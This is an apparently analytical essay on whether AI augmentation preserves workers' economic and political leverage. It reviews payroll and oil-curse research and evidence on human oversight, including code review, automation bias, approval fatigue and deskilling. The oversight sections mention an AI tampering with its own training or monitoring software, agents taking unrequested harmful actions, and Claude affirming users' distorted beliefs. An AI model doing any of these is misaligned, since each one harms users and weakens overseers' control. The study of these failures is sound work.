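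Payroll records give some indication of what employers are doing now. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, divide them into five groups, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

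They find no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. More recently, Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% over the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

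The gap among young workers has grown from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19%. The November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper gave a figure of 16%, but that figure was adjusted for events at individual firms, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19%.

Firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. They are not dismissing more of them, and base pay has changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. This reduces workers' leverage in a way that is easy to miss, because people who are never hired have no work to withhold and don't belong to the union that might strike over hiring. Experienced staff may even become harder to replace for a while, since fewer people are learning their jobs.

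Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate how automation and augmentation each relate to an occupation's employment growth, holding the other kind of use and total AI use constant. They use Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, into these two kinds of use. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. The link holds in newer usage data, from September 2025 to April 2026, at about 8 points.

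The evidence that augmentation helps is weaker. For young workers, the estimated effect of augmenting use is slightly positive in the older data and slightly negative in the newer data, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The effect is clearly positive in both datasets only for workers aged 41 and over, and is about 2.4 percentage points for those aged 41 to 49. The paper's abstract mentions flat or rising employment where AI complements workers, but the paper describes the pattern in the newer data as "mixed". Augmentation may protect experienced workers without creating openings for people with no experience. The data also cover the use of AI for existing tasks and only partly capture new kinds of work, which economists expect to help workers most.

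Experience may matter because it gives workers tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on this knowledge. Employment of young people has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as that found in textbooks and written procedures. This fits Brynjolfsson's older argument that knowledge in people's heads gives them bargaining power. But Ide and Talamàs assume that AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples, and if they are right, experience may not protect workers for long.

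### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a pattern but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that after the study first appeared, economists at Google attributed the decline to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduces this gap only to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss part of the effect on office jobs.

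Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation, because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners if it is harder to train them at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examine 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and find that the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. In the ADP records, the same kind of adjustment reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They think the results differ because of the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define junior workers differently, one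 by age and the other by the seniority of the role.

The timing partly supports Lambert and Schindler. In their data, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, as the economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. He suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks, which made them easier for AI to take over later. If so, remote work started the decline and AI continued it, and a statistical comparison that treats the two as competing explanations may understate the effects of both.

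Of the adjustments Brynjolfsson and colleagues make, the one for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap most, from about 18 points to 9. This could mean that something else harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

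Some of the decline is also a return to the pre-pandemic level. At the start of the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points undo the earlier rise. The other 17 have accumulated since late 2022 and are harder to explain as a reversal of that rise.

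ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy either. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, small enough to be due to chance. The payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. The evidence is therefore strongest for private-sector office work, where people also use AI heavily.

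The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who have no degree. The result is the same when they count people who want a job but are not looking for one. They find some link between unemployment and the availability of remote work.

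Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the 19% gap, because the gap compares exposed occupations with others and does not measure unemployment. In the ADP records, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by only about 2% since November 2022, as growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may now work in a hospital or a shop, where her bargaining power depends on how easily her employer could replace her.

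## Whether economic power keeps political influence

Defenders of augmentation mostly assume that bargaining power over employers also brings influence over governments, though the two are different. The disempowerment argument rests on a similar assumption, that rulers look after people because they need their work. If this is only partly true, a government could ignore a workforce that is busy and well paid.

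Governments depend on people because they tax what people earn, employ officials, police and soldiers who can refuse orders, and have to worry about strikes and revolts.

Taxes give a government a reason to make its citizens productive. Drago and Laine argue that this is why states build schools, run reliable courts and support small businesses. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest came from taxes on people's earnings and purchases. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

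A government can depend on workers for tax revenue even if they have no leverage over employers. Suppose that machines are perfect substitutes for labour, output is 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the government taxes all income at 30%. If everyone stops working, the owners of the machines lose nothing, but tax revenue falls from 30 to 12. If workers had earned only 10, revenue would fall only from 30 to 27. A government that relies on taxes therefore depends more on workers when labour's share of income is larger.

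The people who work for the state restrain it in a different way. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its police and soldiers, who might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Finally, people whose work nobody needs can still threaten a ruler by revolting.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money without much help from their citizens. In Hazem Beblawi's widely used definition, foreigners pay the income, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people help produce it. Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money taxes its people lightly or not at all, and that its people then demand less say in how it governs. The idea draws on the history of England and France, where demands for representation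 followed kings' attempts to raise taxes.

An economy in which AI had replaced most workers would fit the last part of Beblawi's definition. It might not fit the other parts, because private companies would collect much of the income, some of it from domestic customers, and the government would still have to tax those companies.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and found that greater dependence on oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. Oil exports worth about 45% of national output, as in Nigeria and Kuwait in 1995, would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not.

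The contrast with farming matters for augmentation because farms employ many more people than oil fields per dollar of exports. This suggests that the harm comes from income that requires little labour. But farm income also tends to go to private owners instead of the state, so either difference could be responsible.

Ross also examined how oil has its effect. When he controlled for the share of revenue that governments raise from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Controlling for government consumption shrank it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Each of these explains only a small part of the effect, and the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he used a lag of two or three years instead of one. He also cites a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

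### The dispute over the oil curse

Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, so researchers who compare them may attribute the effects of other differences to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, make this objection to the earlier studies. They add that dependence on resources has causes of its own. For example, a badly governed country may depend on oil because few other industries have been able to grow there.

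To get around these problems, they assembled data going back to 1800 and followed countries over time. Comparing a country with its own past removes the influence of fixed traits such as geography. They also estimated how resource-rich countries might have developed without the resources. They found that growing dependence on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and some of their tests even suggested a benefit. Ross had already reported in a footnote to his own paper that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself.

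In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed the same data and argued that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, but governments took over the industry and began collecting it themselves. An average over two centuries can hide this change. If they are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that taxed AI companies lightly would still depend on taxes from workers, though it might come to depend on the companies in other ways.

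Ross's 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, claims that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This claim is only about governments that are already authoritarian, so it doesn't imply that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. It also has exceptions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Dunning's explanation is that oil money lets a government spend more without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from voters. AI profits might have the opposite effect, because the rich would own the companies that voters wanted to tax.

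Countries that were rich or democratic before they found oil have generally coped well. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points on the democracy scale if income per person is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and an active press, and by 2025 its oil fund held more than $300,000 per citizen.

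Most of the countries leading AI adoption are more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea, which is some reason for optimism. But oil gave Norway's government a new source of money without replacing its police officers, soldiers or civil servants. The evidence from oil is therefore mostly about taxes, and is little help in predicting what happens when a government no longer needs human staff.

### Why elites extended the vote

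Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Drago and Laine take the comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with resource wealth build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler had reason to fear a revolt, even though he hardly needed his subjects' taxes.

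Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a similar explanation for the spread of voting rights in their 2000 paper "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" In their model, the poor can organise a revolution at some times but not at others. The rich could buy them off with higher spending, but everyone knows the rich can cancel it once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes a promise of continued spending believable, because the poor will then help decide future taxes. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent the necessity of revolution.

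Under a constant threat of revolution, rulers may provide benefits without extending the vote, because they never have a safe moment to take those benefits away. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why imperial Germany, which had a very strong socialist party, built a welfare state instead of sharing more power.

On this account, people won the vote because they threatened those in power. Their work helped indirectly, by bringing them together in factories and cities, where they could organise. The account also supports Drago and Laine's hope of using a period of augmentation to gain time, because a temporary advantage can become a lasting right. But such a right is secure only while rulers would suffer for taking it back. Drago and Laine doubt that Oman is a model for the AI era. They expect that a ruler who makes concessions under threat could return to repression, and that AI would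 help him detect a revolt early and put it down with cheap drones.

Not all historians and economists accept that fear drove reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of Britain's elite wanted more people to have the vote so that politicians would compete by providing public services, such as sanitation, instead of handing out favours. If they are right, some elites may share power without being forced to, and people's ability to threaten a government would matter less than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose.

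### Workers who were needed but not free

Many people have done indispensable work without any rights. In 1860, almost four million people lived in slavery in the American South, and the cotton they grew made up more than half the value of the country's exports. If they had all stopped working, the planters' income would have collapsed. They could not stop, because owners, patrols and militias would have punished them violently. The planters had needed their work just as much before the Civil War as during it, but the war gave enslaved people a chance to escape to the Union army. Hundreds of thousands did, in what the historian W. E. B. Du Bois called a general strike.

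A shortage of workers can even give employers a reason to take away workers' freedom. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers are expensive, so landowners want the state to stop them from leaving. Russia bound its peasants to the land while its territory was expanding and they might otherwise have moved away. Scarcity helped workers only where landlords could not stop them from leaving. After the Black Death made labour scarce in England, wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords later imposed stricter serfdom.

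Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still depending on people. They claim only that this dependence limits such abuse, because a society that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. That limit still allows a great deal of oppression. Drago and Laine observe that a successful feudal state had an upper class that lived off illiterate peasants. In their view, industrial states treat people better because they benefit from educated workers and from freedom in science and business.

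The kind of work people do may therefore matter as much as whether anyone needs it. An overseer can see whether someone is picking cotton, but it is much harder to see whether a patent examiner is thinking carefully. Employers who depend on judgment usually have to offer good pay and some independence, which is a reason to augment skilled work. But the same AI that assists the examiner could record every search she makes and flag any decision that differs from its own. Her employer could then control her more easily, even though it still needed her as much as before.

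### Police, soldiers and officials

Even if every private company chose augmentation, the government could still automate its own work. Nurses and electricians might have AI assistants and rising pay in a country whose police had replaced most of their officers with cameras and drones. Their taxes would still matter to the government, but it would have fewer employees who could refuse an order and less reason to fear a protest.

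Military technology has changed the distribution of power before. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of how competition shapes states, which compares bronze with iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Once iron let rulers arm much of the population, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change if they let a few people defeat a much larger number. People would still have to build and maintain the weapons, but a government can hire technicians from a small, carefully chosen group.

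Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate even if their leaders don't want to oppress anyone, partly to keep up with rival countries and partly because AI systems can process cases faster and apply rules more consistently. Citizens might notice less crime and petty corruption, but they might also find it harder to challenge a decision. A committee can ask an official why she refused a permit, but an automated system's reasoning may be too complex to review without another AI system.

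These are forecasts, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how far the change has gone. They propose measuring, among other things, how complex legislation has become and how large a role AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security forces, neither of which wage and employment figures would show.

Governments could also choose AI that assists their own staff rather than replacing them. As in the example of the minister and her ten advisers, this would preserve human discretion only if many people still had to take part.

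### Culture outside work

Workplace policy has even less influence over culture, because most people take in culture after work. An examiner whom AI assists rather than replaces may still go home to news that AI selected, films that AI wrote, and a conversation with an AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues think the appeal of such companions is easy to understand, since few people get unlimited patience and affection from others. As more social life takes place through AI, people who avoid it may miss out on conversations and friendships.

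AI can also influence culture without anyone planning it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, not only because people liked it.

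If AI-made culture leaves people isolated or convinced that politics is pointless, they may not use the leverage they have. A steady wage doesn't prevent this, but it lets people pay for newspapers, clubs and unions that might help them resist.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose influence in one area can recover it through another. People might elect a government that regulates the companies they work for, for example, but the companies can also influence the government. AI companies already have an incentive to oppose regulation that would reduce their future profits, and AI systems may become better than people at finding ways to turn one kind of power into another.

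Attempts to protect people can create new weaknesses. For example, redistribution can make them dependent on the state. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what they hear. But if voters had more direct power, the laws would reflect any preferences that manipulative content had shaped. The incentives to adopt AI also exist separately in companies, governments and private life, so people can lose influence in all three even if none of the losses causes another.

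If people kept earning income from work, disempowerment would spread more slowly from the economy to the state. The government would still need taxes from wages, and companies that needed skilled employees would have reason to support good schools. Workers could also pay for campaigns and unions. But millions of workers must organise before they can use their money for political influence, while a few AI companies can each decide alone to spend a fortune on lobbying. This imbalance could grow even if labour's share of income stayed the same, because AI companies might gain at the expense of other businesses.

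Labour income would do much less to protect people's political influence if the loss began with the state automating its own work, such as policing. Suppose the electricians who maintain a country's data centres go on strike for a say in how the government uses AI. A government with human police has to order officers to break the strike, and some of them may sympathise or have relatives in the union. A government with automated surveillance and drones could identify the organisers before the strike began and force the other electricians to keep working. They would then be unable to withhold their work, even though the government still needed it.

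## Whether a person in the loop keeps control

A police officer can restrain a government only if she understands its orders, is free to refuse them and has some reason to. People who supervise AI systems are in a similar position. For example, a patent examiner who has to sign an agent's draft before it goes out controls the result only if she knows what the agent did, can judge it, has enough time and the authority to refuse, and has a reason to use that authority. A rule that requires her signature gives her at most the authority. If she lacks any of the rest, the agent in effect decides, even though she is still in the loop.

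Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a similar criticism in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them. He thought the policies could even do harm, because promising a human check made it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. In his view, an agency should have to produce evidence that its oversight works before relying on it. Legislators have kept writing oversight duties into law, and there is now much more evidence about how people carry them out.

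### Time to review

Some of the best evidence on whether people have time to check AI's work comes from programming, because software companies record every change to their code and who reviewed it. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

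The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
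| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By the end, these percentages apply to about 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number that drew written comments therefore rose by roughly two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 is about 0.65, against 0.39 before), and the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 is about 0.99, against 0.11). The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment doubled. Reviewers were apparently already giving as much careful attention as they could.

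Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI's work were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. A shortage of time therefore explains the decline better than complacency about AI in particular.

Although people reviewed less, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one stayed about the same. Developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A sceptic about human review could also argue that the missing reviews had never caught much, since people had approved about half of all pull requests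 without comment even before the target.

The flat rates can't settle that. A high merge rate is weak evidence of good code once the check before merging has become more lenient. People undo a change only after they notice a fault, so having fewer careful readers could lower the reversal rate even if faults increased. Some faults take longer than two weeks to show up, and the data do not cover outages or how hard the code has become to maintain. Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. A company's reversal rate could stay low for years while the number of people able to take over from the AI shrank.

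This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, but human review is limited elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and finds that human reviewers now leave fewer comments per thousand lines of code, on both AI-assisted and other changes. Longer changes would lower that rate even if reviewers were just as careful as before. Still, this group includes companies whose staff would have to notice if an AI system tampered with the software that trains or monitors it.

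### Attention

Even with more time, a reviewer may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Medical AI in clinical use makes far fewer mistakes than the suggestions in this experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the results can't predict error rates in a hospital. But they suggest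 that experience reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

People can also be misled when a system fails to flag something, which is the kind of error a supervisor is there to catch. In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts.

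Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those given deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which doctors followed bad advice about as readily when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. The weakness is therefore in how people take advice generally, and AI greatly increases the amount of advice they receive.

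People who use AI agents often approve actions instead of answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention.

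Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, who were not told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. In this check, another AI system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

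The company had a commercial interest in this result, because it wanted users to switch to the automated check, which lets agents work longer without interruption. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer looking after her employer's database. Anthropic reports that in real use, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

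People are much less passive when the agent presents a plan. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often, and the user probably has an opinion about them, whereas she may hardly understand a single command out of context. The patent examiner would have more control if the agent asked her which inventions to compare than if it asked her to approve each document it opened. She would still depend on the agent to follow the plan.

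As people gain experience, they also tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the AI and intervening when needed. In an earlier Anthropic study, which jc-aiwiki summarises, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% rather than 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they step in when something looks unusual.

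This could be a sensible way to use limited attention. It could also partly reflect the default settings, because Claude Code required manual approval by default and people may have changed that once they knew how. Anthropic acknowledges this in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Neither figure measures how often users interrupt at the right moment. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, which means many people no longer have to opt out of manual approval. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

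### What the reviewer can see

An attentive reviewer can still miss a fault if it doesn't appear in the cases she sees. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez explains that the doctors using it saw alerts one patient at a time and had no way to judge its accuracy across thousands of patients.

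A system can also be accurate at the wrong task. One American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse reviewing one recommendation could hardly have discovered this bias.

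Unger and Narayanan's "white box" agents, which show their sources and intermediate steps, would help people catch errors in a single case but would help less with errors that show up only in statistics. They also help only if the account they give is true. Sánchez warns that many methods for explaining an AI system's output produce an approximation after the fact, which can make the system more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

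AI can explain another AI's work to the reviewer, but this doesn't always help either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers read unfamiliar code with or without an AI assistant and then took a four-question quiz. They scored almost the same, 3.22 with the assistant and 3.23 without. They reacted 11% more slowly with the assistant in a separate task that measures mental effort, although they did not report finding the work harder. Most quiz scores were near the maximum, so the assistant might have made a difference with more difficult code.

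### Skill with and without AI

The safety report cites a study in which clinicians' unaided detection dropped after they began using AI. Budzyń and colleagues published it in a *Lancet* journal in 2025. The clinicians were 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study included only examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres began using AI for other patients with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

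The researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, and a change in the season or in the mix of patients might explain part of the drop. A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

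| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. However, some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

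Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If that explains the difference, it is reassuring for a hospital that wants to return to working without AI, but less so for oversight, because a supervisor has to catch mistakes while using the system every day.

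People who use AI while learning a skill face the different risk of never acquiring it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that people who questioned the assistant and worked through its answers tended to keep up with the group without AI, while those who handed it the work tended to do badly. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who handed over the work may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

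Another experiment in the same review, by Contractor and Reyes, had the opposite result. Among its 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In further trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their unaided performance afterwards, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Whether people learn from an assistant or use it in place of their own thinking appears to depend on what they ask it for.

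Her finished work may not show which of these happened. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI averaged 0.89 on a coding assignment, while those without it averaged 0.69. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those without it. Someone who relied on grades to choose who should supervise a coding agent would have picked the students with AI.

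Tests without AI could help employers tell who is competent. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He argues that qualifying rounds that prohibit AI admit people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. A patent office could test its examiners this way, and have them handle some applications without AI to maintain their skills, as pilots do by flying by hand. Both measures would take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

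### Freedom and reasons to refuse

An examiner may know that a draft is wrong and sign it anyway. The software company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests. A reviewer who sent one back slowed a colleague's progress toward the target and got no credit under this measure for finding the fault. This gave reviewers an incentive to approve, though the study did not test whether it influenced them. Some companies also pressure employees to use AI. He and colleagues cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools.

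The law can also discourage people from rejecting an AI's recommendations. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a correct one. If the AI is usually right, agreeing with it is safer for her career even when she has doubts. He recommends that doctors record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and suggests that hospitals study how often doctors disagree with the AI. A doctor who never disagrees may have stopped checking the recommendations, although the AI may instead be very accurate.

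An examiner's economic leverage also affects oversight. If the office can't easily replace her, she can safely reject a hundred drafts and defend her decision to her manager. If the office keeps her only because a regulation requires a signature, it has a reason to prefer someone who signs quickly. Augmentation that preserves scarce skill could therefore support oversight as well as wages. But even a well-paid expert has a reason to approve drafts if her bonus depends on output, and leverage doesn't give her more time to review them.

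### Whose judgment people express

People who use AI for advice do not formally supervise it, but they still have to decide whether to accept its advice. *Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, examines how often they might give up that judgment. Its four authors, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, work at Anthropic and two other institutions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI models to classify the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them.

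They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a developer wants to clear a local forest. An AI assistant might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking the economy above nature when she would not do so on reflection. Or she might know what she thinks but, because she is short of time, submit a public comment written by the assistant that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants using satellite navigation.

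A single conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In those conversations, Claude typically agreed with something the user already believed, such as an elaborate theory that people were persecuting her. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

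The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the classifications are imperfect and cover only one company's product.

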